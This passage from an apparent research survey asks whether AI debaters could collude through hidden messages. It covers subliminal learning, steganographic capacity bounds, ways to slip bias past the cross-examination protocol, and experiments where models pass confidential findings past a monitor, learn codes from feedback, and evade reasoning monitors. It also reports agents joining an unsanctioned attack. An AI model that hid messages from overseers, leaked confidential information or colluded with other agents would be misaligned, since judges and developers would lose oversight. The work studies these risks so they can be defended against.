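The effect depends on a shared starting point. Among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and those two reportedly began from the same initial weights. If the numbers had contained an ordinary reference to owls, the other models should have been able to learn from it too.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why the starting point matters. In a simple case, a network has one numerical output, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change *ε*Δ to its weights, where Δ is the direction of the change and *ε* its size. Let *g*(*x*) describe how strongly the output for input *x* responds to each weight. The trait then changes the teacher's output for *x* by about *ε*(*g*(*x*) · Δ). A student that learns to copy this output moves its own weights along *g*(*x*),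 in proportion to the change. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is therefore proportional to

*ε* × average of (*g*(*x*) · Δ)².

A square can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or, at worst, stays the same distance away, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the two start from different weights, the student mostly learns to imitate the teacher as it was before acquiring the trait, and the trait has almost no influence. The theorem covers only one small step of training, whereas the experiments used many steps and filtered the teacher's output.

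It is unclear how general the effect is. In open models from the Qwen family, Cloud and colleagues found large effects for a few animals and weak or no effects for most. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that students inherit the trait only sometimes, and its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

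Subliminal learning is poor evidence that copies already have a private language. The student acquires the trait because training changes its weights, whereas in a debate B reads A's argument with its weights fixed. When Cloud and colleagues put the same numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's preference for the target animal did not reliably increase, even when the prompt contained the whole dataset. They also asked a model to identify the hidden trait from the numbers, and it did no better than chance.

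The student also acquires a general tendency from thousands of examples, whereas B needs to get a specific instruction from a few paragraphs. However, the teacher was not trying to signal anything. A model that fails to read accidental traces in a prompt might still be able to read a signal that another copy chose deliberately.

Subliminal learning could matter more between debates. Developers might train a new debater or judge on transcripts from earlier debates. If the new model came from the same base model as the debaters, it might learn from harmless-looking transcripts to lose debates on purpose. The experiments did not use debates, so this is an extrapolation.

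### Using different models for the two sides

A designer could assign the two sides to models from different developers. Neither debater could then assume that its opponent had learned the same things in training, and the same options would be less likely to stand out to both. A debater that recognized the other's signal would also be less likely to cooperate, and might instead use the signal to win.

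Some evidence suggests that being copies of the same model would help two debaters share a code. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family gave less varied answers, and so coordinated substantially better than a mixed group of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI models. The mixed group still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions. Different developers train on much of the same public text, so their models share many associations.

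Some options would also stand out to almost any model. If four items on a list are alike and the fifth is different, two players can settle on the fifth even if they would rank the others differently. Since B needs only one bit in the wheat debate, a simple code would be enough, and different models are most likely to share simple codes. Using different models should therefore make a detailed code much harder to agree on, but it offers less protection against a simple one.

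A designer who wanted to avoid shared weights would need models that differ in origin, not only in name. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are separate products, but they passed preferences to each other in training. The designer would also need to know how each developer built its model, which outsiders often cannot check.

Using different models also means the debaters are no longer evenly matched, as they are in self-play, so the judge might favor the more capable one. If the same two models trained against each other for a long time, they could also learn a code through practice, even without shared weights. Changing opponents often during training would give any one pair less time to develop one.

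## How much information an argument can hide

Two debaters who share a code can hide a message only in their choices about what to write. If the wheat debate had only one acceptable opening, B could predict what A would write and would learn nothing from reading it. Real arguments allow many choices, and information theory gives an upper limit on how much information those choices can carry.

### The choices in an argument

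A debater who knows which side to defend still chooses how to word each sentence, how to order the points, which examples to use, which evidence to cite, which of the opponent's claims to contest and how much to write. The table gives a hypothetical number of equally good options for each choice. If a debater is equally likely to pick any of *N* options, the choice can carry at most log₂ *N* bits, which is the number of times you double 1 to reach *N*.

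| Choice | Options | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Two phrasings for each of 20 sentences | 20 |
| Order | Any order of three points | 2.6 |
| Examples | One farm out of four | 2 |
| Evidence | Three documents out of eight | 5.8 |
| Claims contested | Any, all or none of three claims | 3 |
| Length | Short, medium or long | 1.6 |

Wording can hide the most information because every new sentence adds room for more. The other choices can hide less and are riskier to use, since they affect how strong the argument is. A debater that picks a weak document to send a signal may fail to persuade the judge.

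The figures can't simply be added up, because one choice often restricts another. If A uses a particular farm as its example, it may have to cite the document that describes that farm.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Debaters usually prefer some options to others, which makes their choices more predictable. Entropy takes this into account. If a debater picks option *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the entropy of the choice *X* in bits is

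*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easy to predict.

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is, but a receiver may not recover all of that information. Mutual information measures how much the receiver learns. If *M* is the hidden message and *Y* is the text the receiver reads, then

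*I*(*M*; *Y*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *Y*),

where *H*(*M* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about the message that remains after reading. Suppose A sends one of two equally likely signals and B misreads it 10% of the time. B starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and is left with 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that the sender can achieve by changing how often it uses each signal. In this example, the capacity is also 0.53 bits per signal, so over a long series the debaters could use redundancy to send about 53 reliable bits for every 100 signals. A can also make a single bit more reliable by repeating it in three separate choices. If B goes with the majority, B gets the bit wrong 2.8% of the time, provided the misreadings are independent.

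Motwani and colleagues require only that a hidden channel have mutual information above zero and that the observer not notice it. By this standard, a signal that B often misreads still counts.

### Choosing three pieces of evidence out of eight

Suppose A has eight pieces of evidence and room for three in its opening. It can choose and order three of them in 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways. If an honest debater would be equally likely to choose any of these arrangements, the choice can carry log₂ 336, or about 8.4 bits.

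An honest debater would probably favor some options, though. The inspectors' report might be much stronger than the rest, and it might make sense to present it first. If honest debaters use one particular selection and order half the time, and divide the other half evenly among the remaining 335, the entropy falls to 5.2 bits. If they use the favorite 90% of the time, it falls to 1.3 bits.

In the wheat debate, A needed to send only one bit. The debaters could treat half of the 336 equally good options as "debate as usual" and the other half as "leave the third claim alone." A would have 168 ways to send either message, so it would seldom have to weaken its case.

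A strong favorite makes this much harder. If honest debaters use the favorite 90% of the time, A can depart from it in only one debate in ten without changing the overall pattern. If A wants B to stay silent in half of their debates, it can send a clear signal in only a fifth of those, even though the entropy is above 1 bit. But if A wants B's silence in only one debate in ten, it can signal clearly every time. A debater that colludes rarely can therefore hide its signals among the unusual choices that honest debaters sometimes make.

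### Cachin's measure of secrecy

The cryptographer Christian Cachin turned this idea of an ordinary pattern into a measure of secrecy. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) credits him with defining steganographic security through relative entropy, which is also called divergence. Let *C*(*x*) be the probability that an ordinary writer produces text *x*, and let *S*(*x*) be the probability that a writer with hidden messages to send produces it. The divergence is

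*D*(*C* ‖ *S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂(*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)).

It is zero only if the two kinds of writer produce every text equally often. The larger it is, the easier the writers are to tell apart.

Suppose honest debaters open with the yield figures 50% of the time, while debaters that hide messages do so 60% of the time. If they differ in no other way, the divergence is about 0.029 bits. If a judge knows these rates and knows that half of all debaters hide messages, the judge's best guess from one opening would be right only 55% of the time.

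However, divergence adds up over independent debates. After 100 debates by the same pair, it reaches 2.9 bits, and a judge who counted the openings could tell whether the pair was signaling about 84% of the time. Debaters with a slightly unusual style might send a few hidden messages undetected but would struggle to do so over many debates.

If the divergence is exactly zero, the scheme is perfectly secure. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) explains that no statistical test can then reliably detect a hidden message. Even the cleverest judge learns nothing from the text alone about whether it contains a message.

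Perfectly secure schemes can hide a substantial amount of information. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) presents such schemes for sources in which each letter depends on a limited number of earlier ones. As the text gets longer, the number of hidden bits per letter approaches the cover text's entropy per letter. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) defines secure capacity as the most information a sender can transmit while keeping the probabilities of both error and detection as small as desired.

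These results describe what is possible over long texts, so they may overstate what a debater can do in one opening. For example, the debater with a 90% favorite had an entropy of 1.3 bits but couldn't always send one bit. A scheme that reaches the limit may also be too complicated to use. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* cites a proof that, for the most irregular sources, schemes that are both fast and perfectly secure must be exponentially complex.

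A sender can hide less if it starts with a finished text and can make only small changes. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* shows that, when the warden only reads the text, the capacity is the maximum entropy of the final text given the original, subject to the limits on secrecy and on how much the sender may change. If A drafted an honest opening and then changed only the order of its three points, it could hide at most 2.6 bits.

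A language model can hide at most as much information in its text as the entropy of the text that readers see. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different sequences of tokens can produce the same visible text. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) derives a capacity limit for perfectly secure schemes from the visible text, because a receiver can't tell apart token sequences that produce the same text.

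Modern models may also leave less room for hidden information than older ones, because their token predictions have lower entropy (*A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, 2025). But a debater doesn't need much. Even if each token had only 0.1 bits of entropy, a 400-token argument would still have 40 bits of entropy.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that perfect security doesn't require a shared secret either, as long as the hidden information already looks like random noise. If A's signals look random, a judge who learned the code could decode every opening and still be unable to tell deliberate signals from accidental ones, because honest openings would also decode to something that looks random.

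The judge might still learn something from B's reply, because zero divergence in A's openings doesn't guarantee zero divergence in the whole transcript. If B overlooks a serious flaw whenever A's opening decodes to "leave the third claim alone," and never otherwise, B's omissions will correlate with A's hidden messages across many debates. A judge who knew the code could look for this correlation, but one who didn't might notice only that B misses more flaws than expected.

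### Meaning and wording

So far, the judge has only read the arguments. A judge who could have them rewritten would remove some of the debater's choices and leave others. To work out which ones survive, it helps to separate what a debater means from how it words it. If *M* now stands for the meaning and *W* for the wording, the entropy of the two together is

*H*(*M*, *W*) = *H*(*M*) + *H*(*W* | *M*).

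The first term, *H*(*M*), is the semantic entropy, the uncertainty about which meaning the debater will express. The second is the uncertainty about the wording once the meaning is fixed. In the evidence example, the selection and order of the documents contribute 8.4 bits. If A could word each version in 1,024 equally likely ways, the wording would add 10 bits, for a total of 18.4.

Motwani and colleagues use this separation to bound how much of a hidden message can survive paraphrasing. They treat a language model as first choosing a meaning and then choosing words for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning but chooses new words independently of the old ones. They prove that, after ideal paraphrasing, the capacity of the hidden channel is at most the semantic entropy.

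This holds because the new wording depends on the original text only through its meaning. The receiver therefore can't learn more about the original than the meaning reveals, which is at most the entropy of the meaning. In the example, ideal paraphrasing removes the 10 bits in the wording but may leave all 8.4 bits in the evidence, far more than A needs to tell B to leave the third claim alone.

How much hidden information remains after paraphrasing depends on what the paraphraser treats as meaning. If it could also shuffle the three pieces of evidence, it would remove the 2.6 bits in their order and leave 5.8, but the order may matter to the argument. Motwani and colleagues describe a similar problem for agents working on a task. If an agent's order of work depends on events the monitor can't see, the monitor may not be able to tell whether the agent chose that order for practical reasons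 or to send a message.

Motwani and colleagues think that hidden messages will on average fall short of the limit in practice. One reason is that text can be ambiguous. "She has wings" might describe a bird or be a metaphor. Suppose a debater chooses among four equally likely meanings, which carry 2 bits, but two of them would be written in the same words. The receiver could then distinguish only three cases, so the debater could send at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Imperfect encoding methods would reduce the amount further.

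The theorem may also understate how much debaters can hide, because it uses the entropy of the meanings that the model ordinarily chooses, and a debater might choose unusual ones. If honest debaters use one favorite selection of evidence 90% of the time, the semantic entropy is 1.3 bits. A debater that used all 336 options equally often could send 8.4 bits, but it would use the favorite only once in 336 openings, and the divergence from honest debate would be 7.1 bits. A judge with a good idea of what honest debate looks like would soon notice. The theorem is therefore best understood as a limit on debaters that also need to look ordinary.

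Real paraphrasers fall short of the ideal and may preserve some of the original wording, so only experiments can establish how much gets through.

### Extra information in a debate with the right verdict

Debaters can also have freedom of choice when a protocol checks their claims for accuracy. Holland and colleagues study this freedom in the cross-examination protocol, where each claim is a number and small departures from the truth are easy to measure.

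In their framework, debater A tries to maximize

Φ + *λ*Ψ,

where Φ is the task objective, Ψ is a latent objective (one that the task doesn't mention) and *λ* is how much weight A gives it. Φ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. A may use only strategies that keep its probability of winning above a chosen threshold.

The latent objective in the analysis is to reveal a hidden fact, *Q*, which is either +1 or −1. In the unsafe bridge example, *Q* could be whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. Ψ is the mutual information between *Q* and everything the verifier sees, beyond what the question already reveals.

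The debate is about a long computation, which may include random steps and human judgments. A claims that its probability of ending in "yes" is at least two thirds, and B disputes this. The protocol then works as follows:

1. In each round, A reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1.
2. The debaters combine two random numbers, and the result determines the bit according to the probability A reported. If the report is 0.4, the bit is 1 with probability 0.4.
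3. B accepts the report or halts the debate to challenge it.
4. If B halts, the verifier samples the disputed step many times. A loses if its report differs from the verifier's estimate by at least 1/(4*d*), and otherwise wins.
5. If B never halts, the last bit of the computation decides the debate.

The number *d* sets the protocol's precision. It is larger for computations whose final answer is more sensitive to small errors, and it is always at least 150.

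An honest A estimates each probability by sampling and reports the result. A biased A also estimates by sampling, but before reporting the result it adds a small amount Δ if *Q* is +1 or subtracts Δ if *Q* is −1. With an estimate of 0.4000 and a Δ of 0.0004, it would report 0.4004 or 0.3996.

Holland and colleagues prove that a bias below 1/(16*d*) hardly affects the verdict, even against an honest cross-examiner. When *d* is 150, this limit is 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. If the computation ends in "yes" exactly two thirds of the time, a debater with a bias below the limit wins between 65.4% and 68.0% of the time.

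Larger biases are riskier for A. The honest B in the analysis challenges any report that differs from its own estimate by at least 1/(2*d*). If A's bias is exactly that size, eight times the limit, A has about an even chance of being challenged in the first round alone, and it would almost certainly lose the challenge. Small biases are safe because sampling always produces some error, which the protocol has to tolerate.

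#### How the disclosure grows

The information that the verifier's view reveals about *Q* grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the bias and *T* is the number of rounds, until it nears the limit set by the entropy of *Q*. Doubling the number of rounds roughly doubles the information revealed, and doubling the bias roughly quadruples it.

The square appears because nearby probabilities are very hard to tell apart. If the true probability is 0.5 in every round and the two values of *Q* are equally likely, one bit of the computation reveals about 2.9Δ² bits about *Q*. With a bias of 0.0004, that is less than a millionth of a bit, so ten rounds would reveal almost nothing.

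After a million rounds, the computation would contain an average of 500,400 ones if *Q* were +1 and 499,600 if it were −1. The count would typically vary by about 500 through chance. A verifier looking for this difference could guess *Q* correctly about 79% of the time, even though each report was accurate enough to pass.

This is a gap in the protocol's guarantees, but how much it matters in practice depends on the length of the debate. The protocol is designed for computations too long for the verifier to repeat, so a million steps is plausible. A debate in ordinary prose might have only five or ten rounds, and a bias this small would reveal very little to its judge. Prose arguments also have no numerical tolerance, so we can't use the limit of 1/(16*d*) to work out how far a debater could slant them.

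#### Checking many rounds together

Holland and colleagues first consider rewarding A for accurate reports. They conclude that this isn't enough in general, because A might value the latent objective more than the extra reward.

They then propose a second kind of challenge. Besides disputing the latest report, B can claim that A's reports have drifted in one direction over the last *W* rounds. The verifier makes its own estimate for each of those rounds, adds up the differences between its estimates and A's reports, and rules against A if the total is at least √*W*/(4*d*) in either direction.

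This works because random errors partly cancel out. Over *W* rounds, their total typically grows in proportion to √*W*, while a steady bias of Δ per round adds up to *W*Δ, so the bias is easier to detect over a longer window. Holland and colleagues prove that if the bias is at least 1/(*d*√*W*), A wins with probability at most 1/150 against an honest B. If A's claim is true and its reports are unbiased, it wins with probability at least 3/5.

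Catching biases below the old safe limit of 1/(16*d*) requires a window longer than 256 rounds, so the new check would add nothing to this guarantee in a short debate. Reducing the limit by a further factor of ten requires a window 100 times as long.

The verifier also has to do much more work. When *d* is 150, a challenge to a single report requires about 29 million samples. A challenge over 256 rounds requires about 560 times as many, because it needs samples for every round and more samples per round to keep the error low. The debaters' sampling work per round doesn't increase.

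The check is meant to catch a bias that stays in one direction, so departures that cancel out within the window could pass it. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep the transcript free of hidden information.

#### What the opponent could learn

Holland and colleagues measure what the verifier's view reveals, so applying their results to messages between debaters is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the opponent also sees the bits of the computation and can learn at least as much from them as the verifier can.

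The opponent, B, may learn far more. In Holland and colleagues' analysis, if nobody halts the debate, the verifier's view contains only the bits, but B sees every probability that A reports. They show in the proof that when a challenge brings A's exact report before the verifier, that one number can completely reveal *Q* to an observer who knows the size of the bias and how many samples A took. If B knew these things, it might need only one report, rather than a million rounds, to receive a one-bit message. Less precise reports would leave less room for this, though Holland and colleagues caution that a change in precision would need its own analysis.

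The new check would also do little to stop debaters that are already colluding, because only B can start it, and a B that was colluding to receive A's messages would have no reason to.

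## What experiments show about hidden messages between models

An argument can carry a hidden message between two debaters only if one can write the message into ordinary text and the other can read it. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly in tasks where the two models have the same goal. In 2024, leading models often failed even when asked to hide a message. Some 2026 models succeed reliably and can work out a code between them without help.

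### Hiding a message on request

Motwani and colleagues built a test suite that measures each skill involved in steganography separately, then tests whether models can coordinate secretly while an overseer model reads their messages. They ran the tests on six models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.

GPT-4 handled the basic skills fairly well, converting text into a standard computer encoding and back 92% of the time and into a simple cipher and back 54% of the time. Perfectly secure steganography is harder because a sender has to know how likely it was to write each possible next word, then match hidden messages to words without changing how often each word appears. GPT-4 could sometimes report such probabilities in toy examples, but it could work out the most efficient matching only in the smallest cases, and it couldn't encrypt text with a shared key unaided.

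In the group test, pairs of GPT-4 models hid messages by modifying ordinary text and coordinated without alerting the overseer about 26% of the time. Motwani and colleagues concluded that models at the time could not use advanced methods, and that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk. They also warned that colluding models might gain an advantage over an equally capable overseer. Agents with tools have since overcome some of these limits, and Rippin and colleagues reported in 2026 that tool use makes undetectable steganography possible.

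In another demonstration by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment adviser with inside information. It was told not to share the information and that an overseer read its answers. GPT-4 refused to reveal the information until the user supplied shared knowledge that could serve as a key and that the overseer supposedly lacked, and then passed it on in disguise. This fits the earlier argument that a penalty for open collusion makes secrecy attractive. However, it was a single demonstration, and a person provided the key and received the message.

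More recent work shows that models quickly learn to hide messages. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares two abilities. In hidden messaging, a model conceals information it already has. In hidden reasoning, it reaches an answer using reasoning steps concealed in text that seems to be about something else.

In one experiment, researchers trained an open model from the Qwen family on both hidden messaging and hidden reasoning. The model earned more reward when a program could recover more of the hidden values from its text, and less when a monitor found the text suspicious. Hidden messaging became almost perfectly accurate within about a hundred training steps. Hidden reasoning reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps (guessing would have scored 50%). The model learned hidden reasoning only on a different task,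 whose answers involved many arbitrary choices. Its accuracy on that task rose from chance to 100% in about twenty steps.

Some current models can hide a message without being trained to. Schulz and colleagues gave eight models a description of a method and two worked examples. With several combinations of model and method, the model hid the message accurately and the monitor didn't flag the text as suspicious.

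A debater would need only the easier ability, sending a hidden message. In the wheat debate, A can decide privately which claim B should leave alone, and then has only one bit to send. So the difficulty of hidden reasoning does little to prevent collusion between debaters. But in all these experiments, the researchers either asked for a hidden message or rewarded the model for producing one.

### Learning a code from one bit of feedback

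*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models could develop a code that nobody had supplied or requested. In the simplest experiment, a sender sees one of four secret values and chooses one of four summaries of an inspection report. The summaries all express the same public facts, and none mentions the secret. The receiver reads the chosen summary and guesses the value. Both then learn whether the guess was right, but the receiver doesn't see the correct value after a wrong guess.

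The researchers didn't train the models during the game, but each model could read its own record of earlier rounds. They told the sender to keep the secret confidential. They also told both models to maximize the team's score, without explaining that the team scored only when the receiver guessed correctly.

The feedback is enough to learn a code this small. Four summaries can stand for four values in 24 ways, so identifying the code takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Each round provides at most one bit, so a receiver that starts with no knowledge of the code may need five or more rounds.

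Suppose the sender sticks to one code, and the receiver learns the meaning of each summary separately by trial and error. The receiver has a one in four chance of being right the first time a summary appears. Because it rules out each wrong guess, its overall chance rises to two in four the second time and three in four the third, and from the fourth it is always right. Dineen and colleagues calculate that this receiver would average about 71% accuracy after eight rounds and 99% after 24. A receiver that also used the fact that each summary stands for a different value would average 97% after eight.

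The problem is harder for real models because the sender might keep changing its code, and neither model is told there is a code to learn. Even so, in six of nine model pairings, the receiver was doing better than chance after 24 rounds. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles, the receiver was right 95% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Success also depended on which model sent the messages and which read them. Sol correctly read about 65% of messages from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When Sonnet read Sol's messages, its accuracy was 25% because it made the same guess every time.

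To test the effect of feedback, the researchers stopped games between two Sol models after eight rounds, when accuracy averaged 54%, and then continued each game in two versions. After 16 more rounds, accuracy was 88% with feedback and 58% without it. Exchanging more messages helped very little unless the models learned whether they had succeeded.

### Messages that pass a monitor

In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary work, the sender belonged to a security company and knew which of four network connections was malicious. The receiver worked for a customer and had to choose one to block. In each round, the sender wrote a 12-to-20-word summary of the same public report. The researchers told it to keep its finding confidential and to include only what the report supported, but the sender and receiver scored as a team whenever the receiver blocked the malicious connection.

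A monitor compared every message with the report and had instructions to block unsupported content and anything that seemed to disclose the finding, including coded messages. Sol was both the receiver and the monitor in every game. Five models each played ten games of 60 rounds as the sender. Terra and Luna are other versions of GPT-5.6, and Opus 5 is another Anthropic model. The table gives average results at the end of the games.

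| Sender | Messages delivered | Correct choices | Correct choices without the receiver's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

Sol and Terra passed the finding on in all ten of their games, and Opus did so in three. Luna's messages usually reached the receiver but didn't help it choose. Sonnet scored far below chance because the monitor rejected most of its final messages and each rejection counted as a wrong choice. In the last column, the receiver still chose a connection after a rejection, so Sonnet scored at about chance.

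Identifying one of four equally likely findings takes two bits. If Sol's few errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, each short message conveyed about 1.9 bits, more than A needed in the wheat debate.

The receiver's history served as the shared key, and Sol's messages were almost useless to the same model without it. A receiver with the history followed whatever message it got. When the researchers swapped in a message that Sol had written to signal a different finding, the receiver chose that other finding in all 160 tests. With only the last eight rounds of history, it was still right 95.6% of the time.

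Some messages broke the rules slightly, for example by claiming more about the investigation than the report did, and a few contained a recognizable code. Dineen and colleagues separately examined 228 final messages from Sol and Terra that had neither problem. The receiver identified the finding in 220 of these when it had its history and in 63 when it did not. So most of the information was in choices that broke no rule about content.

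In one of Opus's three successful games, however, the receiver identified 13 of 16 findings even without its history. The messages contained a code that a new reader could work out, so a monitor with better instructions might have caught it.

Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold, because Sol and Terra succeeded reliably and Luna did not. But Sol's success also depended on the setup. In an earlier study with confidential inspection summaries, pairs of Sol models met the researchers' standard in only two of twenty games. The standard required accuracy of at least 75%, and accuracy had to fall by at least 30 percentage points whenever the researchers replaced the message or removed the history. All seven pairs met it in another version that openly allowed the sender to signal. The two versions differed in other ways too, so this permission may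 not explain the whole difference.

The results also don't establish that Sol meant to disobey. The researchers gave it a rule against disclosure and a score that rewarded disclosure. It could have favored wordings that had worked before without planning to reveal anything, though this would harm a judge as much as deliberate disclosure would.

### Expectations the models already share

Two models that meet for a single debate have no shared history to learn from, so they would have to rely on a code that both find natural. Dineen and colleagues tested how well this can work by asking separate Sol senders and receivers to match four values with four sentences. The request was open, so these tests measure the models' ability to coordinate, not their willingness to break a rule.

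When the sentences had an obvious order, senders and receivers sometimes matched them to values the same way every time. In one set, a new receiver identified every value before receiving any feedback. The researchers then assigned the values to conflict with the obvious order. The receiver got every value wrong at first, which is worse than guessing, but learned the new code within eight rounds.

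Agreement was weaker when the sentences had no natural order. For four ways of describing the same inspection, separately questioned senders and receivers matched about 65% of the time. But when the researchers made a sender use the code that both roles favored most, new receivers' initial accuracy was 25%, no better than chance. In a third set, separate senders and receivers always agreed when questioned, but receivers identified only 59% of the values at the start of the game. High agreement in a questionnaire therefore doesn't guarantee that receivers will decode a message correctly.

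Shared expectations matter more as codes get larger. With 64 sentences in a natural order, receivers started at 94% accuracy, compared with less than 2% for guessing. When the researchers shifted the assignments, accuracy started at zero and was still only 3% after 24 rounds. The receiver had seen at most 24 of the 64 sentences by then, and it did not work out the rule for the rest. Two debaters could hardly learn a large arbitrary code in a few debates, but they might be able to use one without practice if it already seemed obvious to both.

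In these larger games, both models could see the full list of possible sentences, but a debater can't see what else its opponent might have written. In the test closest to this situation, Sol wrote its own descriptions for 16 values without a list. The receiver identified 59% of the values before any feedback, compared with about 6% for guessing. However, the sender was trying to be understood and didn't have to satisfy a monitor or win an argument.

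### Training that penalizes visible reasoning

Training can also produce codes that nobody asked for. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They rewarded a model for correct answers and penalized it when its written reasoning contained forbidden words. The total reward was

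*r* = *r*_task − *p*_CoT,

where *r*_task is the reward for the answer and *p*_CoT is the penalty on the reasoning. A model can avoid the penalty by writing nothing useful, but then its answers get worse. It does best if it keeps the useful information and expresses it in a way that the monitor doesn't recognize.

The researchers tried this on three tasks. In the first, a small Qwen model multiplied numbers while the monitor banned a list of ways to write multiplication. The model switched to one that was not on the list. The researchers expanded the list twice, eventually to about 70 terms, and each time the model switched to another unlisted one.

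In the second task, a model had to track which side of a coin was showing after a series of flips. It learned to replace the forbidden words with arbitrary symbols and still answered 98% of questions correctly. A further test showed that the model needed the information these symbols carried. When the researchers began its reasoning with a fixed symbol, regardless of what the coin showed, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they inserted the same opening without a symbol, accuracy stayed at 98%.

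The third task used stories about what different characters knew and believed, with a penalty for mentioning certain names. The model learned to refer to those characters in other ways. It then did the same for characters whose names had never appeared in training, so it had learned a general method of substitution.

These results are easy to overstate because the monitor only searched for forbidden text, and only one of three final runs on the coin task succeeded within six hours. Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning stayed legible and was not hidden inside innocent text. Their objection is fair if steganography has to fool an attentive reader, but Skaf and colleagues define it relative to a particular monitor, and by that definition their models did hide information. A judge reading a debate would be harder to fool than a search for forbidden text, but might still be easier to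 fool than the debate's designers want.

Penalizing suspicious wording in debate may likewise only teach debaters to word things differently. But in these tasks, the sender and receiver were the same model, which got a higher reward by keeping the information. In debate, B gets a lower reward by obeying A's message. So a penalty on wording gives debaters a reason to disguise signals only if they already have an incentive to send them.

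### Players whose interests partly conflict

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of models that did not simply share a reward. Two copies of a model played standard games from game theory, either once or for ten rounds. Before choosing a move, each could send ten numbers with no assigned meaning. The researchers also instructed the copies to have either a "cooperative" or a "selfish" personality.

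In one of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player receives a penalty of 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives no penalty and the other receives 5. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A message might help the players trust each other, but one player might also use it to deceive the other.

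The copies kept choosing from a small set of numbers, often related to the payoffs, and in repeated games they tended to settle on fewer of them. In single games, the receivers' moves depended on numbers written by another copy, but not on random numbers that the researchers inserted in the same way. This suggests that the receivers responded to something in the copies' choices and not merely to the presence of numbers.

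However, the messages didn't reliably produce cooperation. Their effect varied by model and game, and when at least one copy was selfish, structured messages tended to reduce cooperation. Buscemi and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025, so stronger models might use the numbers better. The numbers were also visible, so the experiment tested signaling but not concealment. Still, it qualifies Dineen and colleagues' results, because copies that can send and notice signals don't necessarily cooperate when each could gain by letting the other down.

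### How these settings differ from debate

Agents also coordinated without permission outside such games, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Researchers from METR, an AI-evaluation organization, and Redwood Research report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents wrote in readable shorthand, so this was not steganography. They also shared an aim, whereas debaters compete for a judge's verdict.

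The table compares the main experiments with an ordinary debate between trained copies.

| Setting | Rewards | Contact | Feedback | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dineen and colleagues, security task | Shared | 60 rounds | Success or failure after each round | Record of earlier rounds |
| Skaf and colleagues | One model, so no conflict | Within one answer | Reward during training | Changes to the weights |
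| Buscemi and colleagues | Partly opposed | One or ten rounds | The other player's past moves, in repeated games | Record of earlier rounds, in repeated games |
| Debate between trained copies | Opposed | A few turns | The verdict | Changes to the weights, unless the debaters keep records |

The GPT-4 pairs in Motwani and colleagues' overseer test also shared a goal, since they succeeded or failed together. Dineen and colleagues' receiver gained a point by reading the message correctly. In a debate, the receiver's ability to read such messages would usually hurt the sender. If A's wording revealed which claim was weakest, B could attack that claim and win, and A would learn to stop revealing it. The experiments show that Sol can learn a code when both sides benefit from it, but not that it would build or obey one when only its opponent benefits.

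A debater without records of earlier debates is also like the receiver whose history Dineen and colleagues removed, so it would have to rely on expectations it already shared with its opponent. This barrier would be much lower if a company gave its debaters lasting memory, since eight remembered rounds were enough for Sol to keep reading an established code.

A verdict is also less informative than the right-or-wrong feedback in Dineen and colleagues' game. Suppose B always loses when it correctly reads A's signal to hold back, and loses half the time when it misreads the signal. If both cases are equally likely, the verdict gives the debaters only about 0.3 bits of information about whether the signal worked. Learning one of 24 codes would then take about 15 debates instead of five, even if both debaters learned as efficiently as possible.

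Training could make up for this because it involves thousands of debates. The weight changes would act as a kind of memory, and when one model plays both sides, it learns to send and read signals at the same time. But training would also discourage B from obeying, though the exploration problem that Buhl and colleagues describe could limit this effect.

### Experiments with trained debaters

No one appears to have published the most relevant experiment, which would train two debaters against each other and then test whether their arguments contain hidden messages. Researchers have trained debaters this way, but to find out whether debate improves the judge's decisions or the quality of the answers.

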